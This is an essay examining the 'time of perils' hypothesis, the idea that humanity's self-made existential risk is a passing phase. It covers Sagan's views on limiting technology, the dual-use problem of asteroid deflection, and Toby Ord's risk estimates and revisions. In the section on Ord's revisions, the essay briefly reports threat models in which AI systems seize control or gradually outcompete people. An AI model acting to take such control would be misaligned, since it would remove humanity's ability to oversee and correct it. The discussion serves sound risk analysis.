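# The time of perils: whether humanity's self-made danger is a passing phase, and whether technology should be limited to survive it

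## What the claim of a time of perils says

The time of perils is a supposed stage in the history of a technological civilisation when it has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. The astronomer Carl Sagan coined the phrase in his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*, and the philosopher Toby Ord gave the idea its best-known modern form in 2020. They think humanity entered this stage recently and can become far safer if it survives. If the danger does pass, a civilisation that gets through a few bad centuries may have a very long future. Otherwise, surviving this century mainly means facing the same risk in the next.

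The danger in question is existential catastrophe, which is the extinction of humanity or the permanent destruction of most of what its future could have held. Existential risk is the probability of such a catastrophe, usually given per century. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) counts three forms: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. Because the loss must be permanent, a pandemic that killed 95% of the world's people might not qualify. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) that the survivors might rebuild.

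Philosophers have not settled exactly what counts as an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's original definition, in *Existential Risks* (2002), concerns "Earth-originating intelligent life", so the replacement of human beings by a worthy successor need not count. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks whether the definition should refer to a loss of potential or of expected value. A disaster that left recovery possible but very unlikely would destroy most of the expected value but not the potential. Modellers tend to avoid these questions. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), treats every existential catastrophe as an extinction, which loses some detail but makes the calculations easy to follow.

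Natural risks include asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, while human-made risks include nuclear war, climate change, engineered pathogens, advanced AI and whatever else people may build. The evidence about natural risk is much better because humanity has a long record of surviving it. According to the review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ord infers from some 2,000 centuries of human survival that the total natural risk is below one in 2,000 per century. If the risk were one in 100, the chance of surviving that long would have been about two in a billion. This inference has a known weakness, because people can only observe a history in which humanity has survived. Human-made risk has no comparable record, since nuclear weapons have existed for less than a century and the other technologies that worry Ord most are newer.

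### Three claims in one

The time of perils hypothesis combines three claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. Existential risk was low for nearly all of human history.
2. Existential risk is high now.
3. If humanity survives a limited period, existential risk will fall to a very low level and stay there.

None of the three claims follows from the other two. Someone who doubts that a nuclear war or an engineered plague could kill everyone can accept claim 1 and reject claim 2, which is reasonable given how little evidence there is. The Notre Dame reviewer says a more sceptical way of estimating unprecedented events might give a risk of one in 1,000 for the next century, compared with Ord's one in six. Claims 2 and 3 could also both be true if claim 1 is false. Humanity would then have been lucky to survive 2,000 centuries, and the present would be the last part of a long dangerous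 period. Claim 3 could be true and claim 2 false if risk is low today and stays low.

Most of the dispute is over whether claim 3 holds if the first two do. The usual reason for believing claim 2 is that humanity has built technologies of unprecedented destructive power. But future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will be higher later. Thorstad concludes that anyone who believes claim 3 needs a separate argument that humanity will soon learn to manage what it builds. That seems right, and it means that no amount of evidence about present dangers can establish the hypothesis by itself. The argument does not show that risk will rise, since the protective uses of technology grow too. Bostrom sketched three reasons, each needing its own defence, why the next few centuries might be a "critical phase" with much better odds afterwards: machines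 far more intelligent than people might guide the civilisation, it might spread over many planets, or it might have already made and survived most of the dangerous inventions there are to make.

Writers do not always mean all three claims when they use the name. The entry *Time of perils* (2022) on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website where much of this debate takes place, defines the hypothesis as the view that existential risk is unusually high at present. "Unusually" is ambiguous. If the comparison is only with the past, the definition amounts to claims 1 and 2. If the comparison includes the future, the definition also implies that risk will fall, though perhaps only slightly. If risk fell from one in six per century to one in a hundred, the present would be unusual, but humanity would still have little better than a one-in-three chance of lasting another hundred centuries.

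Some versions contain far more than three claims. *Charting the precipice*, a report by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares ways of doing good, considers a version in which AI is both the main danger and the main way out. It breaks the case for acting on that version into 18 premises and finds it reasonable to give them a low probability of all being true. But several of the premises concern ethics and the value of the future, so not all doubts about the combined case are about how risk will change over time.

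### Four courses and the arithmetic of surviving them

If existential risk is *r* in every century, the chance of surviving *n* centuries is (1 − *r*)^*n*. With a risk of one in six per century, about 16% of civilisations would survive ten centuries, and half would be gone before the end of the fourth. With a risk of one in ten thousand per century, about 99.9% would survive ten centuries. But a risk of one in ten thousand per *year* is roughly one in a hundred per century, and only about 90% would survive ten centuries.

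Risk can change from one century to the next, and the probability of surviving several centuries is the product of the probabilities of surviving each one. If a perilous period lasts *N* centuries with risk *r* in each, the probability of surviving it is (1 − *r*)^*N*. Survival after that depends on the lower risk that follows, which Thorstad calls post-peril risk.

The future could take at least four courses from a starting risk of one in six. The figures in the table are illustrations, not forecasts.

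| Course of risk | Risk per century | Survive 10 centuries | Survive 100 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary peak | 1 in 6 for three centuries, then 1 in 10,000 | 58% | 57% |
| Permanent plateau | 1 in 6 throughout | 16% | about 1 in 80 million |
| Steady rise | 1 in 6, then two percentage points more each century | 5% | none |
| Repeated peaks | 1 in 6 every third century, starting now, and 1 in 10,000 in between | 48% | 0.2% |

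Only the temporary peak fits the time of perils hypothesis. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2020) raises two ways the hypothesis could fail: risk might stay high indefinitely (the plateau), or it might be higher still at some later date (the rise). If risk stays at one in six per century, humanity can expect to survive about five more full centuries. Ord calls the present level unsustainable because a civilisation could survive it for a while, but very few would survive it for long.

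Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* introduces the Great Filters Hypothesis, on which humanity may face several periods of unusually high risk. The time of perils is the special case with just one. The report calls the Great Filters Hypothesis more plausible because it is more general. That follows, since a claim that covers more cases cannot be less probable than one of the cases it covers, but it gives no reason to expect more than one such period.

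A second peak could come from a new family of dangerous inventions, or from a collapse followed by a recovery that took people back through the same dangerous stage. Bostrom thought an endless cycle of collapse and rebuilding unlikely, because its cause would have to be strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but never strong enough to kill the species. A second or third peak doesn't require such a precise balance.

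Over ten centuries, the temporary peak and the repeated peaks give fairly similar odds, 58% and 48%. Over a hundred centuries, the odds differ greatly. People living in the period of low risk after a first peak could not tell from the low risk alone which course they were on. So even a real, measurable fall in risk would be weak evidence for claim 3, unless there were also reason to think the fall would last.

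How low "very low" has to be depends on how long humanity is meant to survive. Ord gives about a million years as the typical lifespan of a mammalian species. At a risk of one in ten thousand per century, humanity would have about a 37% chance of lasting another million years. To have the same chance of lasting the billion years for which the Earth should remain habitable, it would need a risk of about one in ten million per century.

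Bostrom notes that the total probability that extinction has happened by a given date can only go up as the date moves later. But it need not approach certainty. If the risk began at one in six per century and halved every century, the total would level off at about 30%, and about 70% of civilisations facing that risk would never go extinct. If the risk instead fell to a low level and stayed there, the total would still approach certainty.

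### Danger and influence

The time of perils is easy to confuse with a related idea. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", and that humanity would survive its "most dangerous and decisive period" if it acted wisely over the next few centuries. Parfit combined two ideas, that the period is dangerous and that what people do in it matters more than what people do at other times.

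MacAskill distinguishes a time's influence from its danger. He defines influence as the expected good a person can do by spending a given amount of resources directly at that time, rather than investing them for later. A time can therefore be dangerous without offering much influence. If the risk of extinction were high and nobody could reduce it, the time of perils would be real but of no practical interest. A time can also lack influence because people don't know what they could achieve. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has an opportunity to shape the whole human future but no way of knowing it. He calls such a time *pivotal* but not influential.

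The reverse can happen too. Suppose a new technology let the people who first controlled it fix their values in place for good. They might face no risk of extinction and still decide most of what came after. Fixing terrible values in place would be one of Ord's inescapable dystopias, which count as existential catastrophes, so the example works best where the choice is between a good future and a much better one.

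The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that MacAskill's version of the hinge claim departs from Parfit's. In MacAskill's version, people alive today are among the most influential of an astronomical number of people who will ever live. This can be true only if humanity survives for a very long time. Anyone who knew it to be true would therefore know that extinction was not coming soon and would have no reason to hurry to prevent it, whereas Parfit thought preventing it was the urgent task. Mogensen instead requires only that the *expected* number of future people be astronomical, which allows for a serious chance of early extinction.

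Mogensen's reading of Parfit seems the better one. The distinction between danger and influence still holds despite the objection, and it matters for what people should do. Someone convinced of the danger might still do best to save money for a later century with better knowledge and opportunities, if enough of the risk can be dealt with then. Whether the present is unusually dangerous or influential is a separate argument, and much of it depends on statistics.

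Someone who takes the danger seriously still has to ask how long the perilous period will last and what people should forbid in the meantime. If the risk is one in six per century, humanity has a 69% chance of getting through a period of two centuries and a 16% chance of getting through one of ten. On what to forbid, Sagan thought that the civilisations that survive are those that place limits "on what may and what must not be done".

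The two questions must be answered together, because a limit that makes each century safer may also delay the inventions or institutions that would end the danger. Suppose a ban cut the risk from one in six to one in ten per century, but stretched the perilous period from three centuries to six. Humanity's chance of surviving the period would fall from 58% to 53%. If the ban stretched the period to only five centuries, the chance would rise slightly, to 59%.

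## Sagan on civilisations that gain the power to destroy themselves

Sagan makes his remark about limits in "To the Sky!", a chapter of *Pale Blue Dot* in which he briefly imagines what might happen on any planet where intelligent life evolves.

1. Life evolves, and eventually so does intelligence, because it helps a species to survive, "at least up to a point".
2. The intelligent species discovers that nature follows laws. Knowledge of those laws lets it save lives and take them, both on a scale never seen before.
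3. Very quickly, by the standards of a planet's history, the species builds things that can alter its whole world.
4. Some civilisations limit what their members may do, and get through the time of perils. Others are less lucky or less prudent, and perish.
5. Asteroids and comets eventually threaten every planet, so a civilisation that survives its own inventions must also learn to travel in space.

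Sagan writes that this "might be" a familiar story on many worlds. Humanity is the only known example, and it has reached step 3 at most. Most of the difficulty is in step 4. Sagan mentions luck as well as prudence, so a civilisation might survive without limits or perish despite them. He also assumes that the danger eventually ends.

### Two powers from the same technology

Sagan thought people usually flatter themselves when they call their own time special, but he made an exception for the present. For the first time in the Earth's history, a species has both the power to wipe itself out and the power to travel to other planets. Both powers arrived within a few centuries, and Sagan says the same technology brought them. Rockets are his clearest case. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky and Robert Goddard worked out the physics because they wanted to reach other worlds. Wernher von Braun used it to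 build the V-2 missile for Nazi Germany, and a generation later astronauts were walking on the Moon.

Sagan put the chance that someone dropped on the Earth at a random moment would land in this period at less than 1 in 10 million. He doesn't show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, and one ten-millionth of that is 450 years, which fits his "few centuries". He also included future moments. If the Earth has about as long ahead of it as behind it, one ten-millionth of the total is 900 years, and the odds of landing in a 300-year period are about 1 in 30 million.

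The number is less impressive than it looks, because almost all of those random moments fall before there were any people. Humans have existed for roughly 200,000 years, and 450 years is about 1 part in 440 of that. A randomly chosen *person* is even more likely to live in the period, because recent centuries have been so crowded. Sagan also had to assume that the period is short to get the figure, so the calculation can't be evidence that the danger will pass soon. If the danger lasted a million years, the chance of landing in it would be about 1 in 4,500, using the Earth's present age.

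Sagan added that "our leverage on the future is high just now", linking danger to influence 17 years before Parfit wrote about the hinge of history. He also used the pairing of the two powers to reply to the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who had estimated humanity's future lifespan from its age alone.

The power to destroy ourselves and the power to settle other worlds arrive together only on a geological timescale. Travelling to another world is much easier than living there without help from home, and only a self-sufficient settlement would save a species that had ruined its own planet. The first nuclear weapons date from 1945, and as of 2026 no such settlement exists. Sagan thought people could establish bases on Mars within a human lifetime, but that reaching the moons of the outer planets would take many generations. A gap of three centuries is short in the life of a planet, but at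 a risk of one in six per century, about four in ten civilisations would perish during it.

### Limits on Earth and settlements beyond it

Sagan wanted both limits on technology and settlement of other worlds. When the possible harm is "sufficiently apocalyptic", he wrote in *Pale Blue Dot*, people may have to restrict which technologies anyone develops. He pointed out that societies already choose among technologies because they can't afford to develop them all. Alternatively, he wrote, the community of nations might restrain dangerous rulers. He rejected a general return to simpler technology, but thought that keeping the Earth habitable would take changes in government, industry, economics, ethics and religion within decades or even years.

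Sagan argued for settling other worlds mostly as insurance. An asteroid that devastated one world would probably leave the rest untouched. If one society destroyed the ozone layer that shields its planet from ultraviolet light, the others would be warned. Sagan also expected the settlements to grow apart in their customs, values and engineering, and he welcomed this because a more varied species is safer. He thought the cost would be modest, since the spacefaring nations would not even need to double their space budgets.

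Neither measure is enough alone. Limits on technology cannot stop an asteroid or prevent dangers that nobody has foreseen. Sagan recommended settlement partly to protect against such unforeseen catastrophes, but it is far too slow to help with threats that might strike within decades. The urgency has to come from human-made dangers, since Sagan estimates that impacts that threaten civilisation happen about once every 200,000 years on average, or a chance of roughly 1 in 2,000 per century.

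Sagan also thought that people on Earth and the settlers would affect each other. People on Earth might have to be wary of new knowledge and accept "Draconian social controls" while the settlers went on inventing. Once a few settlements could support themselves, people on Earth might be able to relax. The harshest limits would then be temporary and apply to only one planet, which makes them easier to accept. But this works only if the settlers' inventions can't hurt the Earth, and Sagan himself noticed that settlers who could protect the Earth from asteroids would have the upper hand in any serious dispute with it.

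### The asteroid deflection problem

Sagan argues in most detail for limiting a technology meant to protect people. He introduces the argument with the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people blamed a nearby marsh for an outbreak of disease. An oracle told them to leave the marsh alone. They drained it anyway, and the disease stopped. But the marsh had protected the city from its enemies, and in 552 BC an army from Syracuse crossed the dry ground, killed everyone and razed the city.

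Sagan and Steven Ostro, a scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, saw a similar trap in plans to defend the Earth from asteroids (*Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, 1994). The most widely discussed plan was to explode nuclear weapons near an approaching asteroid when its orbit brought it closest to the Sun, where a push has the most effect. A single large blast might break the asteroid apart, so the operators would have to steer it with a series of smaller ones and check its path after each.

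Anyone who can deflect an asteroid away from the Earth can also push a harmless one towards it. Sagan and Ostro admit that this is harder, though not by orders of magnitude. Their example is 1991 OA, an asteroid about a kilometre across that will pass near the Earth's orbit in 2070. They and two colleagues calculated that explosions totalling about 60 megatons, which a small number of existing warheads could produce, could make it hit the Earth. The result would be terrible but perhaps not existential. They put the rough threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid 1.5 kilometres across, which they think would probably kill more than a billion people.

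Even the search for asteroids helps a would-be attacker. In 1994 astronomers knew of only about 100 of the estimated 2,000 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre across, and one of those 100 would come within easy reach about once a century. With a nearly complete catalogue, an attacker might need no more than a few years to choose an asteroid, redirect it and hit the Earth. Sagan still supported the search because it was cheap and prudent, but he worried that maps showing thousands of nearby asteroids would frighten the public into demanding defences against threats that didn't exist.

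Whether to build the defence depends on how likely people are to misuse it. Sagan and Ostro put the chance of a civilisation-threatening impact at about 1 in 5,000 per century, so even a perfect defence would make people safer only if the chance of an equally bad disaster through misuse were lower than that. The real threshold is lower still, because astronomers would probably find a threatening asteroid decades before it arrived, leaving time to build the defence then. Building it early helps mainly with comets from the outer Solar System, which may give only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro think these comets make up at most about a quarter of the hazard, which lowers the threshold to roughly 1 in 20,000 per century. They also doubt that anyone could afford a system able to stop them.

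They concluded that humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting until it found a real threat. In *Pale Blue Dot*, Sagan says people can wait for decades, and probably for centuries, while they improve their political institutions. NASA did not wait that long, and in 2022 it successfully tested asteroid deflection with a spacecraft called DART.

Sagan and Ostro's argument is weakest on the chance of misuse, for which they have no figure. They think it is probably much higher than the chance of an impact, and cite Hitler's 1945 order to destroy Germany. One might object that moving an asteroid takes many people and some would refuse, just as Hitler's subordinates did not carry out his orders to burn Paris. Sagan replies that a secretive dictatorship could tell its crew that they were saving the Earth from an asteroid. That is possible, but it doesn't show that the chance of misuse is higher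 than 1 in 20,000 per century.

Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* gives several reasons to think that Sagan overstated the danger. Steering an asteroid into a small, distant target is harder than making one miss Earth. The weapon would be slow, easy to see coming and likely to harm the attacker too, and the victim might be able to deflect it. Biological weapons would also be a cheaper and simpler way to kill everyone.

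These are good reasons to consider asteroids a much smaller threat today than most other weapons. But the last reason holds only while the alternatives are available. If countries managed to control biological and nuclear weapons, an asteroid would look less absurd to someone set on mass murder. Founders Pledge also discusses the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that space settlement could raise the danger, because colonists could bombard the Earth without ruining their own home. Founders Pledge expects asteroids to remain poor weapons even then. If Deudney is right, the second half of Sagan's answer would make the deflection problem worse.

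Sagan's more general point holds despite the doubts about asteroids. A protective technology can create more risk than it removes, and then it makes sense to limit or delay it. Delaying asteroid deflection added little risk because dangerous impacts are rare and could probably be predicted long in advance. Delaying a defence against a disease that someone might release next year would be much more dangerous. Sagan didn't think every technology was more dangerous than the problem it solved. He regarded most of the problems that technology causes as matters of wisdom or timing, such as choosing the wrong refrigerant when better ones were possible.

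### Technological adolescence

Sagan had held a version of the idea for about thirty years before he wrote of a "time of perils" in 1994. In *Direct Contact Among Galactic Civilizations by Relativistic Interstellar Spaceflight* (1963), a paper based on a 1962 talk to the American Rocket Society, he tried to estimate how many civilisations in the galaxy could communicate between the stars. He reckoned that one appears about every ten years, so the number in existence is about a tenth of their average lifetime in years. He considered two extremes, one in which a civilisation destroys itself within a century of reaching this stage and another in which it learns to live with itself and lasts for more than 100 million years. He thought a civilisation that survived the first century was unlikely to destroy itself later.

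Sagan guessed that at least a few per cent of civilisations would be long-lived. That gave him an average lifetime of ten million years and about a million civilisations in the galaxy today. The estimate would hold even if more than nine in ten civilisations destroyed themselves, met some natural disaster or stopped communicating, so there could be many surviving civilisations although each new one was unlikely to last.

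By 1978 Sagan was calling the dangerous stage "technological adolescence". He argued in *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* that a single radio message from another civilisation would show that a species can live through it, because the senders would almost certainly be far more advanced than humanity and would have survived. The message might even contain advice on how to do it. The reasoning is sound, but one survivor would prove only that survival is possible, not how many other civilisations had failed.

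The same hope appears in *Contact*, Sagan's 1985 novel about the discovery of such a message. In a passage reproduced on the website Quotewise, many people take comfort from the message because it seems to show that technological civilisations don't inevitably destroy themselves. In the film version, the astronomer who found the signal says she would ask the aliens, "how did you survive this technological adolescence without destroying yourself?" Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opens his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* with that scene. He applies the question to AI, which he expects to give humanity enormous power before its institutions are ready.

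For much of this time, Sagan worried mainly about nuclear weapons. Sagan (1980), in *Cosmos*, wrote that technology was letting people explore the universe and "reduce the Earth to chaos". He then worked with the scientists who identified the possibility of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. Earlier estimates of deaths from a nuclear war had run to several hundred million, but in 1983 Sagan thought nuclear winter might kill everyone. He estimated that extinction would also prevent about 500 trillion future lives, assuming that humanity could otherwise last ten million years with a steady population.

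He returned to the subject in a commentary for the tenth-anniversary release of the *Cosmos* television series, which the blog post *Our Technological Adolescence* transcribes. He said that there were still about 50,000 nuclear weapons, and that a tiny fraction of them could cause a nuclear winter. He added that the discovery of nuclear winter had grown out of research on dust storms on Mars. Sagan saw this as another link between the two powers, since exploring other planets had helped people understand a threat to their own.

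The appealing name "adolescence" makes the hopeful part of the idea seem more natural than it is. Teenagers mature simply by staying alive, which most of them do, but a civilisation might grow more powerful without maturing.

### Who sets the limits, and why the danger would end

Sagan gives no general rule for deciding which technologies to restrict. "Sufficiently apocalyptic" clearly covers a system for directing asteroids at the Earth, but many technologies have a small or disputed chance of causing a catastrophe and large, certain benefits. His case for delaying asteroid defences is easy to accept because the delay does so little harm, but it is less helpful for judging technologies whose delay would cause deaths.

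It is just as unclear who should set the limits. Sagan thought no single nation could be trusted with the means to move asteroids, and Sagan and Ostro considered it wildly unrealistic, in the politics of 1994, to rely on the United Nations or on rival nations keeping one another in check. Sagan hoped that a shared threat would push countries to build better institutions. He also warned that an elite with the power to control all new knowledge would abuse it. So he needed an authority that could stop a secretive dictatorship without becoming one, but he didn't describe how anyone would create such an authority.

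Sagan expected the danger to *stay* low because of a kind of natural selection. In 1963 he thought that a surviving society would select its own members in a way that kept it stable. In *Pale Blue Dot* he argues that violent and short-sighted species will destroy themselves, so any humans who reach the stars will be wiser than people are now. This kind of selection explains why long-lived civilisations would tend to be careful, but it gives no reason to think that humanity will become one of them.

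This selection may also work slowly. Suppose half of all civilisations are careful, with a one-in-1,000 risk of destroying themselves each century, and half are careless, with a one-in-six risk. The careful ones would make up only 55% of the survivors after one century and 86% after ten. If the careless had a one-in-ten chance of surviving a century, the careful would make up 91% of the survivors after the first. Sagan's claim that a single century is enough therefore makes sense only if the danger is extreme.

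Sagan expected technological species to gain powers far beyond anything people can now imagine, and a civilisation that had learned to live with nuclear weapons might still fail to survive a later invention.

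## Ord's argument that the present level of danger cannot last

Ord builds on Sagan's account and estimates the size of the risk. He calls the dangerous period the Precipice, comparing it to a crumbling cliff ledge reached on a long journey. He argues that it began with the first atomic test in July 1945, when human-made risk first exceeded natural risk. He thinks the danger has grown since the early decades, and estimates the existential risk at about one in a hundred for the whole twentieth century and one in six for the hundred years from 2020.

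Ord attributes the rise in risk to a gap between humanity's power and its wisdom. Technology has improved exponentially, while he thinks humanity's wisdom has grown "only falteringly, if at all". By wisdom he means roughly the maturity, coordination and foresight needed to avoid mistakes people could never recover from. He expects the risk to keep rising as long as the gap widens.

### Where the one in six comes from

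Most of Ord's one-in-six estimate comes from technologies that were immature or hypothetical when he wrote. "Unaligned AI" in the table means AI whose goals conflict with human interests.

| Cause | Ord's 2020 estimate for the next 100 years |
|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Unforeseen human-made dangers | 1 in 30 |
| Other human-made dangers, such as nanotechnology and permanent dystopia | 1 in 50 |
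| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural dangers | 1 in 10,000 |
| All causes | 1 in 6 |

If the causes were independent, the separate figures would combine to about 18%, which is close to one in six. AI makes up about half of that total. Nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage together make up less than 2% of it, even though nuclear weapons started the period.

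Ord can use humanity's long record of survival to assess natural dangers, but he has to reason from the science for the rest. A 2021 review in The New York Review of Books summarizes his reasoning. The blasts and fires of a full-scale nuclear war might kill 250 million people. Spreading deadly fallout over the whole Earth would take an arsenal ten times the present size. Nuclear winter probably wouldn't kill everyone, though Sagan feared it might, and New Zealand might come through with most of its technology and institutions intact. Ord thinks even 20°C of warming would leave enough land, water and food for some people to survive. A runaway greenhouse effect that boiled the oceans would kill everyone, but he thinks it is probably impossible. The one-in-1,000 risk he assigns to each of nuclear war and climate change seems to be mostly an allowance for the science being wrong.

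Ord gives engineered pandemics a much higher figure because biotechnology keeps getting cheaper and easier to use, so more people could cause a disaster on purpose or by accident. His one in ten for AI is harder to trace. The New York reviewer thinks he took a 50% chance that AI surpasses human intelligence within the century and multiplied it by a one-in-five chance that the result is catastrophic. If so, the total risk depends heavily on the one in five, and someone who preferred one in fifty would get a total of about one in ten.

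Ord says these estimates are judgements, asks readers not to treat them as objective or precise, and warns that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". In the forum post *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* (2020), the user MichaelA objects that even this is surprisingly confident, because estimates of such events might be wrong by several orders of magnitude. MichaelA also questions why environmental damage should be as dangerous as nuclear war and ten times as dangerous as natural pandemics. The oddest estimate is the one in 30 for unforeseen dangers, since nobody can study a danger that nobody has thought of. It may still be better than zero, because someone who drew up the same table in 1930 would have left out nuclear weapons.

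Ord's margin of error, a factor of three in either direction, greatly affects how long humanity could expect to last. If every figure in the table were three times too high, the total risk would be about one in 16, and humanity would have an even chance of lasting eleven centuries. If every figure were three times too low, the total would be about 47%, and that period would shrink to little more than one century.

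### What Ord has revised

In *The Precipice Revisited* (2024), Ord reassessed the four best-known human-made dangers. He judged that climate risk had fallen, nuclear risk had risen, and the risks from pandemics and AI had risen in some ways and fallen in others. He gave no new figures because none of the old ones had changed much, given how rough such estimates are.

Ord had two reasons to lower his estimate of climate risk. Emissions were heading for the lower half of the range scientists had considered, well below the path assumed in the direst predictions. Scientists had also narrowed their estimate of how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. For forty years the likely range had been 1.5°C to 4.5°C, with about a one-in-six chance of something even higher, and it became 2.5°C to 4°C. Ord points out that people brought about the first change, whereas the second was a discovery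 about how the climate had always worked. This distinction is useful for judging any fall in existential risk, because learning that a danger was always small doesn't show that humanity is getting better at handling danger.

Nuclear risk, by contrast, increased. In 2020 Ord had called war between great powers in the coming decade "almost unthinkable". Russia then invaded Ukraine, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals was due to expire in early 2026 with little prospect of a replacement. The MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, withdrew from the field. Ord thought it likely that the number of warheads would grow again after decades of decline. That would undermine his original estimate, which was low partly because nobody knew of a way for the existing arsenals to cause extinction.

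Scientists produced several Covid vaccines within a year, when experts had expected it to take at least two. But Britain and the United States spent disappointingly little on preparing for the next pandemic, and more people might learn from language models how to make a dangerous virus. Ord was somewhat reassured that the leading AI systems now learned from human writing, which is full of information about human values, and were not inherently agents pursuing goals. He also thought governments were taking the danger from AI more seriously. But the largest technology companies had begun to race each other.

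Some of that reassurance did not last. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, Ord said that developers had gone back to rewarding systems for achieving goals, which was making them behave like agents again. He called the case for existential risk from AI "certainly less speculative now", though still open to dispute. He also described four ways it might happen:

- AI systems take control for themselves.
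- People use AI to seize power and keep it.
- AI helps someone build a weapon such as an engineered virus.
- AI systems gradually outcompete people until they hold most of the wealth and power.

Ord did not know which danger was greatest, and he warned that some remedies for one make another worse. MichaelA had complained that nobody could tell which of several similar dangers the original one-in-ten estimate covered, and that is still unclear.

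In July 2026 Ord gave 2038 as his median date for AI that could take over the world or at least double the pace of science, according to a summary of his interview with Rob Wiblin, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. His 80% range ran from about three years away to more than a hundred. By then he favoured a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

These dates are hard to reconcile with Ord's old estimate. If the New York reviewer reconstructed it correctly, Ord gave advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving within a century. The range he gave in 2026 suggests a chance closer to 90%. If he still thought its arrival had a one-in-five chance of ending in catastrophe, the risk from AI alone would be about 18%, and the risk from all causes about one in four. Ord has not endorsed those figures, and he may now think catastrophe less likely once advanced AI arrives.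 But the lack of a new estimate does not mean that nothing has changed.

### The argument from unsustainability

Ord's argument that the period must be short doesn't need exact figures. It goes roughly as follows.

1. Human-made risk is now high, and it will rise as technology improves unless people make a serious effort to reduce it.
2. A civilisation that faces a high risk every century is very unlikely to survive for many centuries.
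3. So within a few centuries, either humanity will bring the risk down to a level it can live with, or it will destroy itself.

The conclusion follows, although "a few" understates how long the danger could last. At a constant risk of one in six per century, humanity would have a 40% chance of being alive and still in danger after five centuries. Even if the risk rose by two percentage points every century, the chance would be 31%. Ten centuries is a safer limit, since few civilisations would last that long in either case.

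A larger problem is that the argument depends heavily on the risks from new technologies. If the only human-made dangers were nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage, Ord's figures would give a total risk of about 0.3% per century, and humanity would have a 74% chance of surviving a hundred centuries. If the total were one in 1,000 per century, the sceptical figure raised by the reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, humanity would have an even chance of lasting nearly 70,000 years. Such a risk is still unsustainable over a species' lifetime, but it would not make the present a brief and decisive period. So anyone who rejects Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics has little reason to accept his conclusion about timing.

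The argument also assumes that the one-in-six risk repeats every century, but part of it may not. If the main danger from AI comes when it first overtakes people, humanity may face that danger only once. After a good outcome, the risk would drop even if no one had become wiser. Taking AI out of Ord's table leaves a risk of about 9% per century, giving humanity an even chance of lasting between seven and eight centuries. That is still far too dangerous to continue for long. Ord would add that new inventions will probably bring new dangers, though their size is one of the least certain parts of his estimate.

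Even if every premise is true, the argument shows only that the risk will fall *or* humanity will perish, not that the risk will probably fall. The conclusion holds whether a civilisation has a 99% chance of making itself safe or a 1% chance. If the time of perils hypothesis is only that risk will fall provided humanity survives, this objection doesn't affect it. But people who use the hypothesis to argue that the future is likely to be long need to know how probable survival is, and the argument from unsustainability doesn't establish that.

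Around the time his book came out, Ord put the chance that this is the hinge of history at about three-quarters. This was his confidence in the whole story, in which technology raises the risk to a level that can't last and humanity then either ends or makes itself safe. It was not a 75% chance of survival, since extinction next century would also fit the story. The remaining quarter covers the possibility that the story is wrong, for example because the danger is much smaller than he thinks.

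Ord has separate reasons for hope. The greatest risks come from human action, so human action can reduce them, and he sees no major obstacle to humanity lasting millions of years if people made that a priority. This shows that survival is possible, but it is weak evidence that survival is likely, because people also cause wars and have been trying to stop them for a very long time. Ord relies on humanity's wisdom catching up with its power, a process he says has hardly begun.

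### Existential security and what comes after

Ord divides humanity's task into three stages. People should first reach existential security, a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. They should then take as long as they need to work out what kind of future is worth having, a stage he calls the Long Reflection. They should start creating that future only after this second stage.

According to *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, existential security requires the yearly risk either to keep trending downwards or to be extremely low and roughly stable. The risk does not have to be zero. Reducing today's dangers one at a time, which Ord compares to putting out fires, is therefore not enough. He says that humanity also needs arrangements to stop new fires from getting out of control. He expects these to develop over decades, as people come to regard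 existential risk as a serious moral matter, then agree on international norms, and eventually turn them into treaties and governing bodies.

Ord says that these institutions must ensure humanity never once falls victim to an existential catastrophe, "across our entire future". People normally make things safer by learning from failure, as when investigators study a plane crash and regulators change the rules, but nobody can learn from an existential catastrophe. Suppose an institution had to stop one potentially fatal project every year for a thousand years. To have a 90% chance of stopping all of them, it would have to fail no more than about once in 9,500 attempts. Individual safeguards could fail more often than that, as long as others caught the mistake.

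Covid gave Ord a reason to worry about whether any institution could keep preventing existential catastrophes. He had thought highly of the World Health Organization and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and both disappointed him. One possible explanation he mentions is that they had the necessary skills a generation earlier but lost them through decades of disuse. An institution that prevented existential catastrophes would have the same problem in an extreme form, since it might go centuries without facing one. Drills and smaller disasters might keep it in practice, but Ord doesn't explain how to make that work for thousands of years.

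A body powerful enough to prevent every fatal mistake might also be able to impose the kind of permanent dystopia that Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Sagan had the same worry about an elite that controlled new knowledge. In the 2025 interview, Ord includes the use of AI to seize and hold power among the main dangers, which makes the problem more pressing.

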